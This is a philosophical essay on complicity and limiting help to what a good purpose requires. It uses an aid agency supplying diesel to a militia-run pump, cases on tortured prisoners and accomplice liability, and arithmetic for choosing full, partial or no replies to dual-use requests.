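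According to Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, she should also act on the purpose she names. They advise a doctor who treats a tortured prisoner to adopt as her intentions only the reasons that justify treating him. Tadros (2016), in *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For*, argues for this kind of rule using a case from Frances Kamm, in which a country goes to war to stop an invasion and a genocide, but only because the victims will then favour it when they sell their oil. Kamm thinks the war is permissible. Tadros thinks that stopping the genocide could have justified the war but doesn't, because it played no part in the decision. Their disagreement is close to the dispute between Scanlon and the Catholic writers about intention, and people on either side can use the five steps.

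When help can be divided, a good reason for giving one kind may be no reason for giving another. The philosopher Henry Shue makes this point about clinicians who could give their clients therapy, write reports supporting the clients' asylum claims, or do both. The reasons for providing therapy are not reasons for writing a report.

Just war theorists call their rule for finding the least help that suffices the *necessity constraint*. Bazargan (2011) explains in *The Permissibility of Aiding and Abetting Unjust Wars* that the constraint rules out a harmful means to a good aim if a less harmful means would work equally well, even when the good achieved outweighs the harm. The constraint concerns harm rather than quantity. For example, if the director put 250 litres in a locked tank at the pump house, that might well contribute less to the raids than leaving 200 litres in cans at the militia's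 depot.

Weighing, a separate test that Bazargan takes from Jeff McMahan, compares the good an act achieves with the harm it does to people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. An act can pass this test and fail the necessity constraint, or the reverse. For example, the least harmful way to supply the town with water meets the necessity constraint, but it may still kill too many people to pass the weighing test.

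Tadros argues that wars to rescue foreigners from massacre are often unjust even when they save more people than they kill, because a government could save far more people by spending the same money on mosquito nets, clean water or medicines. He cites Benjamin Valentino's estimate that medical aid saves about 3,000 times as many lives per dollar as military intervention. But he adds that stopping an inferior rescue does good only if the better one then goes ahead. Likewise, the director's headquarters shouldn't veto the diesel on the grounds that chlorine tablets would save more lives unless somebody is actually going to send the tablets.

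### Why weighing comes late

Suppose the director first weighs the good the delivery will do against the harm. Five hundred litres will save many people in the town and help the raiders somewhat. The good is greater, so she concludes that the delivery is justified.

Bazargan's 2013 article explains what is wrong with this reasoning. He calls a war *morally heterogeneous* if it has both just and unjust aims and the unjust ones are not needed to achieve the just ones. For example, a country defending itself against an invasion might also fight to free citizens who were imprisoned for crossing the border on their own initiative and murdering civilians. This aim is minor compared with national defence, so someone who adds up the good and bad aims will call the war just. Bazargan questions this comparison because the government could defend the country and leave the murderers in prison, so the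 value of the defence does nothing to justify freeing them.

Bazargan also rejects the opposite view, that a single unjust aim makes the whole war unjust. That view implies that the Allies and the Axis may both have fought unjust wars, and a country that learned its war was unjust would not know whether to stop defending itself or only to drop one objective. Bazargan concludes that we should judge a war's aims one at a time and stop trying to judge the war as a whole. He applies this to the Iran-Iraq war, supposing for the sake of argument that Iran was justified in repelling the invasion of 1980 but not in invading Iraq in 1982. Calling the whole war unjust would suggest that Iran should never have defended itself.

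McMahan had already allowed in *Just Cause for War* (2005) that one war may have just and unjust phases or elements. Bazargan adds that once we have judged the parts, an overall verdict serves no further purpose. This seems right about the diesel. It may be true that the delivery did more good than harm, and someone writing the agency's annual report may want to know that, but the director had to decide separately about 200 litres and about another 300.

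Tadros has a starker example of an act that improves on doing nothing and is still wrong. Derek, a racist, can rescue fifty white people by sacrificing his foot, and the same sacrifice would let him rescue fifty people who are not white as well. Tadros thinks that Derek may refuse to rescue anybody, since a foot is a lot to ask, but that if he is willing to lose it, it would be wrong to rescue only the white people, because rescuing the others too would require no further sacrifice.

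### When the agency can supply the pump

In the first version of the diesel case, the militia will accept 200 litres for the pump, so the help is divisible. The main remaining concerns are theft from the pump house and any credit the commander gets for keeping the taps running.

It is a little hard to work out the least help that suffices, because the pump's needs vary. Suppose it burns between 180 and 220 litres a month, depending on the weather. If the director sends 180 and the month is hot, the town runs out of water. If she sends 220 and the month is cool, 40 litres are left over for someone to steal. She could send 180 and keep 40 in reserve at her own office, which would mean a second trip but would protect the town without leaving spare fuel near the militia. If the second trip is too dangerous, the purpose requires the larger delivery, so sending it doesn't exceed the limit. The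 limit is the least help that can be relied on to suffice, even if less would have been enough had everything gone well.

### When the militia accepts 500 litres or none

In the second version, the help is *packaged* because the commander will shut off the pump unless the trucks get their 300 litres. Bazargan's 2011 article contains the most developed argument that a helper may sometimes give packaged help.

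Bazargan imagines a government, Atrocity, that is massacring its own people. Its neighbour, Intervene, could stop the massacres, but will do so only if it can also annex an unpopulated strip of borderland with valuable oil and gas. The people of Atrocity would rather lose the land than keep being killed. Intervene still acts wrongly by fighting for both aims, because it could stop the massacres without taking the land, and its unwillingness to do so is no excuse. Bazargan compares its conduct to extortion.

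Now suppose that Intervene holds a referendum in which its citizens can vote either for the war with both aims or for no war. A voter can help stop the massacres only by also promoting the annexation, and Bazargan thinks she is permitted to vote for the war and may even be obliged to. Unlike the government, she can't choose the war's aims. Whether an act is permissible often depends on the alternatives, so a person may be right to help the government even when the government acts wrongly.

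Bazargan extends the argument to helpers who serve only the bad aim. Intervene insists on taking the borderland before it stops the massacres, so a soldier may help seize the land if that is the only way to bring about the rescue. A third country that has the right weapons but too few troops may destroy the forts protecting the land in return for Intervene's promise to send soldiers to stop the massacres. Tadros reaches a similar conclusion about Derek. If we can't persuade him to rescue everyone, we should encourage him to rescue the fifty white people, even though this is the only one of his three options that would be wrong for him.

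The commander is in the position of Intervene, and the director is in the voter's. The commander could run the pump and stop raiding, but she can't make him. That would mean she may send 500 litres if the pump and the raids together are better than no help. But Bazargan's example is more favourable to the helper than hers. The annexation injures nobody physically, and Bazargan argues that taking a people's territory violates their rights much less seriously than murdering them. In the diesel case, people die whether or not she sends the fuel. Suppose that 40 people in the town will die of disease this month without the pump, and that the extra fuel makes possible raids in which 5 villagers will die.

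A more important difference is who bears the loss. The people who lose the borderland are the ones the war rescues, and they would accept the exchange. The villagers, however, get no water from the pump and would certainly refuse. The director therefore can't use Bazargan's point about consent and has to rely on how many people are helped and harmed. This doesn't prove that she must refuse too, since governments sometimes rightly impose losses on one group to save many more people in another.

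Tadros thinks the director could not discount the 5 deaths just because the militia, and not the agency, will do the killing. He imagines someone who must reach a nuclear reactor to stop an explosion that would kill thousands. Taking the low road will dislodge a boulder that crushes one person, while taking the high road will dislodge a boulder that a villain will use to murder another. Tadros doubts that the villain's choice makes the second death count for much less. A helper who gives wrongdoers a new opportunity bears a good deal of responsibility for what they do with it. He also accepts that the prohibition on harming people is stricter than the duty to rescue them. Together, these claims suggest that the director would need to save many more people in the town than would die in the villages. Eight times as many may be enough. If sending the fuel would save 40 people but lead to 35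 deaths, it is hard to see how she could send it.

In his April 2026 Blog of the APA essay *War Ethics and Why We Shouldn't Hope for the Best in Iran*, Bazargan-Forward restates his 2011 argument more cautiously. He writes that supporting a package might be permissible if the just aim is very important and the unjust aims are comparatively minor. Raids that kill people are not minor, so on this wording the director's case is at best borderline.

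The argument also conflicts with double effect in one respect. Nobody will stop the massacres until the land has been seized, so Bazargan's soldier does good by means of the annexation. Oderberg's condition on means seems to forbid this. The director would face the same objection if the commander restored the water only after a successful raid.

Bazargan accepts the surprising implication that if Intervene's soldiers are justified in taking the borderland, the soldiers who defend it aren't permitted to shoot back, because their resistance would delay the rescue. But he allows that people who lived on the borderland might have a strong enough reason to defend their homes. The villagers have their lives to defend as well, so the director may be justified in sending a fuel convoy that the villagers would be justified in turning back. That result is uncomfortable, but it seems more believable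 than saying the villagers must wait for the raid.

### When the gift frees other fuel

In the third version, the militia already has 200 litres stored for the pump. The agency delivers another 200 litres to the pump house in a locked tank. None of that delivery reaches a truck, but the commander pours the 200 litres he already had into the trucks.

If he would otherwise have run the pump on his own fuel, the gift adds nothing to the town's water supply, and its whole effect is to put 200 more litres into the raids. The least help that achieves the purpose is then no help, since the town was going to have water anyway. If he would have taken the fuel for the trucks regardless and let the pump stop, the raids are no worse because of the gift, and its whole effect is water. The director usually won't know which of these is true. If *p* is the chance that he would have run the pump himself,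 the gift increases the chance of water by 1 − *p* and the expected fuel for the raids by 200 × *p* litres:

| Chance that the commander would have run the pump himself | Added chance of water | Expected extra litres for raids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 150 |
| 1 | 0% | 200 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate that, oddly, the more the commander cares about the town, the worse it is to give him fuel for its pump. A director who hears that the militia takes good care of the water supply should therefore be less willing to send diesel.

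Bazargan's closest case is a soldier who fights in Atrocity's capital to stop the massacres, which may draw troops away from the borderland and make it easier to seize. Bazargan thinks the soldier is permitted to fight because he can't promote the good aim without also promoting the bad one. This defence applies only if the help does some good, so it works in the upper rows of the table and fails in the last. It also weakens down the table, because the same delivery provides less water and more fuel for the raids in each successive row.

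Locks and meters don't solve this problem, because they only control the agency's own fuel. Repairing the pump so that it burns half as much doesn't help either, because that frees 100 litres. The director does better to help with something the commander would otherwise leave undone. If he has never paid for a clinic and never would, providing one frees nothing. She might also wait until his store is nearly empty, or deliver fuel only after he has used his own for the pump, though she would need some way to check.

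Under these steps, the helper only has to include freed resources in the weighing. If freed resources counted without limit, they would rule out nearly all aid to people under bad governments, including the charity work that Barrera defends. A bag of flour that saves a child from starving is easy to justify even if it spares the militia a few cents, but two hundred litres of diesel for a pump that was already running is hard to justify.

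### Encouraging the next demand

If the director sends 500 litres this month, the commander may ask for 800 next month. Bazargan-Forward, whose essay is about harms of this kind, argues that it can be wrong to support even a just war. For example, if country A overthrows the murderous government of a small country, B, its success will make it much more willing to use force, and it will go on to invade its large neighbour, C, with far worse results. Anyone who can foresee this has a strong reason not to support the war against B.

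Bazargan-Forward applies the argument to the United States. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and the administration launched strikes on Iran in February. Bazargan-Forward doubts that the raid was justified. But even if it was, he argues, its supporters have reason to regret it, because the attack on Iran would have been very unlikely without the raid's success, and he considers the war with Iran a disaster. He makes a possible exception for Venezuelans, who may be entitled to give extra weight to their own interests.

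A reader objected in the Blog of the APA's comments that the causal link is speculative. Another comment, apparently by McMahan, calls the link speculative but plausible. It adds that if success in Venezuela was likely to encourage further wars, those wars were among the raid's likely bad effects, so the raid was disproportionate and therefore unjust from the start. The difference between the two versions matters little to a helper. Either way, the director has to count next month's raids, so the 5 deaths in the example may become 5 deaths a month for as long as the arrangement lasts. She also has to count the benefit to the 40 people in the town, who will need water next month too.

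Tadros discusses a similar worry about soldiers. Suppose a country will certainly win an unjust war, and one more soldier would shorten it and save lives, but a long and bloody war might discourage the country from starting others. Tadros says that whether this gives the soldier a reason to stay at home depends on how the discouragement works. He sees little objection to staying at home so that the country uses up its weapons. But he thinks it is wrong to stay at home so that the casualties horrify the public, since this uses some people's deaths to protect others. He compares it to refusing to treat a sick man in order to learn more about his disease.

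This distinction limits the director's reasons for refusing. She may withhold the 500 litres because the militia will have less fuel, or because the commander will learn that threats don't work on the agency. If she withholds them hoping that an outbreak of cholera will turn the town against him, she is using the townspeople much as the doctor uses his patient.

### Doctors and tortured prisoners

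Doctors in some prisons face both divisible and packaged requests. In one of Lepora and Millum's cases, interrogators ask a doctor to certify that a prisoner is fit, and they will use the certificate to make the torture as effective and safe as possible. The prisoner has a heart condition and could die if she refuses. With a guard outside the cell, she asks him what he wants, and he says he wants to be kept alive even if it means more torture.

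Lepora and Millum conclude that she should write the certificate, but not the standard one. A full report on his health would expose weaknesses unrelated to the danger to his life. She should describe the risk of death and leave out everything else that might help the interrogators, such as his fear of dying. This is an almost pure case of scoped assistance, because the information can be divided and she discloses only the part that helps keep him alive.

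The amount of detail can matter as much as the number of facts. Lepora and Millum compare two psychologists who know that torturers will read a prisoner's file. One writes that he is terrified of spiders, and the other that he suffers from an anxiety disorder. Both statements are true, but only the first reveals a specific fear that the interrogators could exploit, for example by shutting him in a box with spiders.

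In another of their cases, a doctor can't separate the help from the harm, because the stitches that may save a badly beaten prisoner also make him fit for more torture. Lepora and Millum say she must ask him before deciding whether to treat him, because only he can decide whether he would rather survive and face more torture or avoid it and run a greater risk of dying. If he is unconscious, she should treat him as she would any emergency patient and ask when he wakes up.

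His answer carries so much weight because he receives both the benefit and the harm, as do the people of Atrocity, who would give up the borderland to stop the massacres. Nobody in the diesel case can give that answer. The townspeople can say how much they need the pump, but they can't consent on the villages' behalf to raids.

Shue (2017), responding to Lepora and Goodin in *Complicity and torture*, accepts their view that complicity can be right if one can expect it to reduce the victims' suffering. He doubts that this applies to the largely psychological methods that the CIA developed and the American military adopted at Guantanamo Bay. These methods aim to make prisoners compliant, and to the extent they succeed, a doctor can't take what a prisoner says as his own view. They also rely on disorientation, so the authorities won't let a prisoner form a stable relationship with any one doctor.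 Even if a doctor could tell what was good for a prisoner, the prison is too tightly controlled for her to act on it independently.

The last of these objections is the most serious for the stepwise method. If the interrogators will reject a certificate that mentions only the heart, the doctor must choose between giving the full report and giving none. Shue's doubts about what the doctor can learn from the prisoner are serious too, though they may not apply in every case. Lepora and Millum cite a record of a detainee whom a doctor examined more than twenty-five times and talked with on more than half of those occasions. This shows that conversation was possible, but not that the detainee could speak freely or that the interrogation had left his judgment intact. The case for taking part is much weaker when a doctor can neither find out what the prisoner wants nor limit what she discloses.

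*Clinical care and complicity with torture* takes a simpler view, that it is unethical for health workers to use any medical skill to facilitate torture or allow it to continue. Read strictly, this forbids the limited certificate and perhaps the stitches. Lepora and Millum reply that the codes of medical ethics also tell doctors to act in their patients' interests, so the strict rule settles a conflict within the codes by ignoring one side of it. They would still keep the written rule, because it condemns torture clearly and gives doctors something to cite when they want to refuse. They want medical associations to enforce it case by case, with a confidential body to which doctors could report what they had been pressured into doing.

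An aid agency could use a public rule in the same way. If it announces that it delivers fuel only to pump houses, the director can tell the commander that the decision isn't hers to make. But a commander who knows that the agency makes exceptions has a reason to threaten it, so the rule protects her only if the exceptions are rare or secret.

Lepora and Millum also say that a doctor can reduce her complicity by secretly collecting evidence for investigators. It seems more accurate to say that this improves her conduct as a whole, because the certificate helps the interrogators just as much whether or not she keeps notes. Gathering evidence may be an excellent thing to do after she has cut her help to the minimum, but it isn't a substitute for doing so.

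### Specific direction and necessity

International judges have disagreed about help that serves both lawful and criminal ends. Momčilo Perišić was chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav Army, which sent ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army while that army was besieging Sarajevo and, later, murdering prisoners from Srebrenica. In 2011, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of aiding these crimes, but its appeals chamber acquitted him in February 2013. The majority held that aid must be *specifically directed* to the crimes, and that general support for the war effort of an army also fighting an ordinary war did not by itself show this. The judges accepted that the quantity of aid could be evidence of its direction.

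In January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and other Yugoslav officials and officers, an appeals chamber with a different set of judges rejected the requirement that an accomplice's help be aimed at the crime. It held that someone is an accomplice if their help has a substantial effect on the crime and they know that it assists the crime.

Neither test matches the stepwise limit very well. Suppose the director sends 500 litres because it is the only way to keep the pump running. Under the *Perišić* test, she is probably not liable, because she has supplied a militia that uses fuel for many things. Under the *Šainović* test, she may be liable if she knows about the raids and the fuel contributes substantially to them. Now suppose a friendly general sends the same 500 litres because he likes the militia and doesn't mind what it does. Both tests seem to give the same result for him as for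 her. Neither result depends on what the help was for, whether it could have been split, or what would have happened to the town without it.

Miles Jackson, in *Virtuous Accomplices in International Criminal Law* (2019), argues that humanitarian helpers should have a defence of necessity. The defence usually applies to someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm and had no less harmful way to prevent it. The director could use it if the commander really would have cut off the water, but not if she could have sent 200 litres. The general could never have used it, which gives this approach a clear advantage over narrowing the definition of complicity, since a narrower definition would protect them both.

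The disadvantage of a defence is that it comes late. Under *Perišić*, a prosecutor might never charge an aid worker, whereas a defence may leave her explaining herself in court after months of investigation, with judges second-guessing an estimate she made in an afternoon. Agencies that fear this may refuse packages they ought to accept. That is a good reason for prosecutors to consider necessity before they bring charges, but a weak reason to adopt a test that lets generals send armies any amount of fuel, provided the armies also have lawful uses for it.

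### Helpers who overrate their purpose

All of this depends on a helper's honesty about her purpose, and people who want to help are often poor judges of how much good they do. They may also mistake their own choices for constraints. Intervene can truthfully say that the massacres will continue unless it gets the borderland, but only because it has decided not to stop them otherwise. A director who says that an order "can't be split" because splitting it would take a week of paperwork is treating her own decision as a fact about the world. Bazargan's argument for accepting packages applies to people when someone else has imposed the package on them.

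Lepora and Millum suggest a way to identify a helper's purpose. Suppose two doctors give a prisoner the treatment that both he and his torturers have requested, one because he asked and the other because the prison pays her. We can ask what each would do if the two requests conflicted. The first would follow the prisoner's wishes, while the second would follow the authorities' orders. Similarly, the director can ask herself whether she would stop the deliveries if the pump broke down for good, or would find that the agency had other reasons to stay on good terms with the commander.

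Asking the people the helper claims to be acting for also helps. Oskar Schindler's factories supplied the German war effort, and he used his standing with Nazi officials to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. Lepora and Millum think he was complicit and did the right thing. Many businessmen could have claimed they were staying close to the regime to moderate it, but Schindler could point to particular people who were alive because of what he did, and those people asked him to keep his position.

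Beneficiaries have an interest in the answer, though. The townspeople and the militia will probably both overstate how much fuel the pump needs, because running out is worse for them than having some left over. Someone from the villages would check the figure more strictly. If the director can't invite a villager to do that, she can at least put a meter on the pump. If it shows that the pump burns 170 litres a month, she has been sending 30 litres too many.

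## Helping when the requester's aims are unknown

Unlike the director, who knows what the commander does with his trucks, a trader who sells diesel at the roadside usually knows only that a customer has cash and an empty can. Most customers want to run a pump or a tractor, but occasionally one is a raider. The trader faces a *dual-use request*, one whose answer would serve both harmless and harmful aims. He can't tell whether the *requester*, the person who asks, is a farmer or a future principal. Whether a court would blame him for a raid depends on what he wanted or knew, and legal systems disagree about which of these matters.

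### Wanting a crime and knowing about it

An employee of Britain's National Coal Board weighed a lorry and told the driver it was overloaded, but gave him his ticket and let him leave. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), the Board lost its appeal against a conviction for aiding the driver's offence. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, the court required only a voluntary act of assistance and knowledge of the circumstances. The helper need not want the offence to happen. One of the judges, Devlin, gave the example of a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder. The seller can be an accomplice even if he cares only about his profit.

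The Model Penal Code is more lenient, because section 2.06(3)(a) requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. The official commentary, which the Alaska Court of Appeals quoted in *Mudge v. State*, explains that the criminal conduct must be the accomplice's "conscious objective", though the accomplice need not know that it is a crime. Under the New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Liability for Another's Conduct*, knowing that another person was going to commit the crime is not enough to make someone an accomplice.

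On this standard, the weighbridge operator would probably go free, and so might Devlin's gun seller. That result is easier to accept for the coal than for the gun. Some American states reduce this problem by letting juries infer purpose from knowledge when the crime is serious. Other jurisdictions that started from the Code have changed it. For example, the Marshall Islands' version, reproduced in UNODC's *Section 2.06*, also allows liability based on knowledge. American federal courts disagree too, and Girgis cites two 1962 decisions by the same appeals court that gave different answers.

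The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains both standards. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". The Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had the purpose of facilitating the commission of the crime*, a guide for practitioners, traces this wording to the Model Penal Code. According to the guide, a person who helps out of fear, or who hopes the crime will fail, is not liable even if he knows it may well succeed. Article 25(3)(d) covers contributions to crimes by a group, and one part of it requires only that the helper know the group intends to commit the crime. A post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC argues that prosecutors will usually rely on this part because it requires less, so the long dispute about the word "purpose" may have little practical effect.

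Some judges have tried to make the purpose standard less demanding. In a case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and others, a trial chamber held that the purpose must relate to the act of helping and not to the crime. Rethinking SLIC objects that this makes the requirement redundant, since nobody ships weapons by accident. The legal scholar Thomas Weigend, as Hajdin (2024) reports in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, would require slightly more. He thinks that an arms dealer must aim to help a dictator use armed force, but need not aim at the killing of civilians. Even so, he would acquit a dealer who sells at the regular price on regular terms, and convict one who charges more because of an embargo, because the second dealer has adapted the sale to the crime. A trader who fills a raider's can at the normal price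 has not done this, though he probably has if he opens at midnight and charges double.

The director who sends all 500 litres to save a week of paperwork is an accomplice under *Gamble* but not under the Code's purpose standard. She may also be one under Article 25(3)(d) if her contribution is significant, as the International Criminal Court requires for that provision.

### Ordinary sales that also serve crimes

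Under a knowledge standard, it is unclear whether the trader must stop selling diesel, or bread, to a regular customer once he learns that the customer goes raiding. Hajdin calls such sales *neutral business assistance*, in which a company sells its usual goods through its usual channels for profit, and the goods also help the buyer commit crimes. Marko Milanović, whom Hajdin cites, sees the design of any complicity rule as a compromise between a narrow rule that permits too many harmful dealings and a broad one that discourages useful cooperation.

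American courts have tended to excuse ordinary sales. In a lawsuit over apartheid, a federal court in New York treated specialised military vehicles and customised computer systems, but not ordinary trucks and computers, as substantial help to the South African government's crimes. Hajdin calls this distinction arbitrary, because ordinary goods and money can contribute as much to a crime as weapons can.

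The size of the contribution doesn't separate innocent sales from guilty ones either, because courts have set the minimum very low. In *Wilcox v Jeffery*, an English court convicted a man who had attended a concert by a saxophonist with no right to work in the country, and treated his presence and the price of his ticket as encouragement. International courts require help to have a "substantial effect" on the crime, but this excludes very little. The appeal judges in the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, listed vehicles and fuel among the contributions that could qualify.

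Hajdin therefore proposes that "substantial" should mean that the help does more harm than good. He imagines sending food aid to a country that is attacking its neighbour. Each delivery makes the aggression worse by two points on a scale of ten, but the aid may still be justified if withholding it would cause greater suffering among the country's own people.

Hajdin applies the test to four kinds of sale. If the buyer uses the seller's weapons to commit the crimes, no benefit of the trade is likely to outweigh the harm. If the buyer keeps the weapons in reserve, or buys ordinary goods that make the crimes more efficient, the answer depends on whether the benefits outweigh the harm. If there is no clear evidence that ordinary goods had this effect, Hajdin presumes that the sale does more good than harm. But the seller must stop once it is evident that the goods significantly strengthen the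 buyer's ability to commit atrocities. The trader could therefore keep selling a suspected raider fuel for his generator, one can at a time, but not after seeing the cans emptied into a truck just before a raid.

A series of sales may be wrong even if each one looks harmless. In *Doe v. Nestlé*, the plaintiffs alleged that Nestlé and Cargill had bought cocoa from Ivorian farms that used enslaved children, and had given the farmers money, supplies and training. The court found that this had no substantial effect on the crimes. Hajdin objects that the court should have considered the whole relationship. Farming supplies might do more good than harm on their own, but a regular buyer shows the farmers that slavery will remain profitable.

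This proposal explains why a supplier may knowingly help a bad government feed people, which a standard based on knowledge alone does not. But it compares the help with no help, so it could permit a delivery of 500 litres even when 200 would have been enough. Hajdin could fix this by counting only the benefits that a less harmful sale would not have provided. Jackson's defence of necessity already has a similar requirement.

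A trader would also find it hard to predict what a court will decide. Hajdin accepts that moral intuitions guide the balancing, and his examples of benefits include the free flow of goods in world markets, which is hard to weigh against a burned village. A trader who wants to stay within the law may prefer a cruder rule that he can apply when making a sale.

### Choosing not to ask

Hajdin assumes for the sake of argument that the seller knows about the crimes. If the seller's responsibility depends on that knowledge, a seller has some reason to avoid finding out. Lawyers call it *wilful blindness* when someone suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, and many courts treat this as equivalent to knowledge. The Model Penal Code similarly counts a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it isn't.

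Some courts have gone further and accepted *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a reasonable person in the helper's position would have known. Hajdin cites a 2002 decision about the oil company Unocal as an example. A trader who sees a rifle under a customer's blanket and looks away is wilfully blind. A trader who has never wondered who his customers are isn't wilfully blind, but he may have constructive knowledge if everyone else in the town knew who they were.

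English courts have been reluctant to blame people for aiding offences they didn't know about. In the case summarised in *Aiding and Abetting Needs Knowledge of Offence*, a landlord had not aided his manager's sale of drinks outside licensing hours, because he didn't know about it. In *Archbolds Freightage Ltd v S Spanglett Ltd* (1961), the court held that a firm had not aided a haulier who carried goods illegally, because the firm didn't know the facts.

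It is less clear how far this protects people who don't ask. Commercial Motor reported the case of a company that sometimes hired vehicles to carry its goods and never asked whether the hauliers had the right licences. The company didn't know about the offence, and the court held that it was not liable. But in *A Warning to Clearing Houses* (1954), the magazine's legal adviser told firms that pass loads on to hauliers that they risked prosecution if they didn't check licences carefully. One possible reason for the difference is that a firm that arranges haulage every day has probably seen the offence before, while a company that occasionally hires a lorry may have no idea how common it is.

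An order can also be suspicious because of its size. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of a chemical that can be used in making textiles or mustard gas. As Hajdin recounts, a Dutch appeal court found that such a large quantity could only have been for mustard gas, and that Iraq had no factories equipped to use the chemical on textiles. The court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. He could have learned much of this by asking which factory the chemical was for.

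Asking about a buyer's aims achieves little, however, if the seller is free to ignore the answer. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg concluded that the banker Karl Rasche must have known what the SS would do with his bank's loans, because bankers find out what a loan is for. It still acquitted him over the loans because it held that making them was not a crime. Hajdin rejects this reasoning, arguing that a loan can help a crime just as much when lending is the lender's normal business.

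The trader should therefore ask a question when something makes misuse unusually likely, such as a stranger wanting 300 litres before dawn, and refuse the sale if the answer is bad. He has less reason to question everyone who wants ten litres, because nearly all of them would answer honestly and a raider would lie by claiming to own a tractor.

### One reply for a thousand people

Suppose the agency also runs a text-message service that gives mechanical advice. Over a year, 1,000 people send it the same message, saying they have lost the key to a locked fuel tank and asking how to open it. 990 of them own the tank or look after it, and 10 are thieves who want to steal diesel from village pump houses. The agency can't tell them apart, so it has to choose one reply for everybody. Some AI developers also instruct their systems to choose replies this way.

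Each requester has only a one in a hundred chance of being a thief, so the agency isn't aware of a high probability that any particular one is. But among 1,000 such requesters, the probability that at least one is a thief is about 99.996 per cent. In *Gamble*, the weighbridge operator knew that a particular lorry was overloaded, whereas the agency knows only about the group. It therefore makes sense to judge the agency's reply by its effects across the whole group.

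A full reply would explain how to open the lock quietly without damaging it. A partial reply would explain only how to cut the lock off, which is noisy and means buying a new one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full reply gives each legitimate requester 10 units of benefit but lets each misuser do 1,500 units of harm, because a town can lose its water when a thief empties the tank. The partial reply gives 8 units of benefit and lets each misuser do only 100 units of harm, because a guard usually hears the thief in time. The harm figures include only harm the thief would not have done without the reply.

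| Reply | Value to 990 legitimate requesters | Harm through 10 misusers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9,900 | 15,000 | −5,100 |
| Partial | 7,920 | 1,000 | +6,920 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the partial reply is clearly the best. To find out when this changes, let *m* be the share of requesters who are misusers. The average result per request is then:

- full reply: 10(1 − *m*) − 1,500*m* = 10 − 1,510*m*
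- partial reply: 8(1 − *m*) − 100*m* = 8 − 108*m*
- refusal: 0

The full reply is better than the partial one when 10 − 1,510*m* is greater than 8 − 108*m*, that is, when *m* is below 2 ÷ 1,402, or about 0.14 per cent. The partial reply is better than refusal when *m* is below 8 ÷ 108, or about 7.4 per cent. Above that, refusing is the agency's best option.

Compared with the full reply, the partial reply reduces the benefit to each legitimate requester by 2 and the harm by each misuser by 1,400. It is therefore better than the full reply unless there are more than 700 legitimate requesters for every misuser, which is the lower threshold expressed as a ratio. The partial reply is worth sending at all as long as there are more than 12.5 legitimate requesters for every misuser.

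If the agency could only send the full reply or refuse, it should refuse once misusers made up more than about 0.66 per cent of requesters (10 ÷ 1,510). At one per cent, it would send nothing, and 990 people would get no help. If it can also send a partial reply, it gives less help when misusers are between 0.14 and 0.66 per cent of requesters, because the partial reply replaces the full one, and more help when they are between 0.66 and 7.4 per cent, because the partial reply replaces a refusal.

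These thresholds depend on how good the partial reply is:

| Partial reply | Full reply best below | Refusal best above |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 8, harm 100 | 0.14% | 7.4% |
| Worth 4, harm 100 | 0.43% | 3.8% |
| Worth 8, harm 900 | 0.33% | 0.88% |
| Worth 8, harm 1,200 | 0.66% | 0.66% |

The range in which partial help is best shrinks from both ends if the partial reply loses more of its value or prevents less of the harm. In the last row the range disappears, because the partial reply keeps 80 per cent of both the value and the harm. Whatever the share of misusers, partial help can be the best choice only if it keeps a larger proportion of the value than of the harm. A reply that is vaguer all round, and so half as useful to everybody, is therefore never better than both of the alternatives.

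The figures for harm also depend on what thieves could do without the agency. If they could already do nine-tenths of the damage with a well-known method, the full reply adds only 150 of harm per misuser and the partial reply 10. With ten misusers, the full reply totals 8,400 and the partial one 7,820, so the agency should give the full reply after all. As with Gardner's arms dealers, though, this doesn't excuse an adviser who never considered what the thieves could do without help.

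The agency can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to ask questions first. Suppose it asks for the serial number on the tank's purchase papers. Finding the number reduces the benefit to each legitimate requester by 1, and nine of the ten thieves give up. If the agency then sends everyone else the full reply, the total is 8,910 − 1,500, or 7,410, which is better than sending the partial reply without asking. But if two thieves get through, the total falls to 5,910, and the partial reply is better. A question that thieves can answer with a plausible lie may do more harm than good, since it takes up honest people's time and makes the agency feel safer than it is.

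### Is it fair to legitimate requesters?

Under the partial reply, the 990 legitimate requesters lose 1,980 between them because of what ten other people would do. They could reasonably complain that they have done nothing wrong, but neither have the people who drink from the pumps, who would lose another 14,000 under the full reply. Some innocent people will lose out whichever reply the agency sends, and it is easier to justify requesters losing a small part of a favour than a town losing its water.

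This answer is weaker when the agency refuses altogether. Suppose misusers make up 8 per cent of requesters. The partial reply would give 920 honest people 7,360 of value and lead to 8,000 of harm, so the calculation favours refusal by 640. It doesn't follow that each of the 920 should get nothing. One might reasonably give extra weight to their claims, or at least look for another way to help them before refusing over so small a difference.

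The averages also don't show who loses most. A partial reply worth 8 on average may be worth nothing to a pump operator who has no tool for cutting locks. The agency can help her by sending a mechanic to people who can prove the tank is theirs, without changing its reply to everyone else. This costs more than a text message, but few people would need it.

### Does anyone know the share of misusers?

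An adviser who has never met the requesters is unlikely to know whether one in a hundred of them is a thief or one in a thousand. But in the original example, the upper threshold is about fifty times the lower one, so her estimate can be badly wrong without changing the best reply.

If she isn't sure that the share falls between the thresholds, she can use her average estimate, because each total changes linearly with the share. If she thinks 0.1 per cent and 3 per cent are equally likely, the average is 1.55 per cent, which favours the partial reply. Wrongly sending the full reply is also much worse than wrongly sending the partial one. The full reply loses about 40 per request compared with the partial one if the true share is 3 per cent, while the partial reply loses about 0.6 compared with the full one if it is 0.1 per cent.

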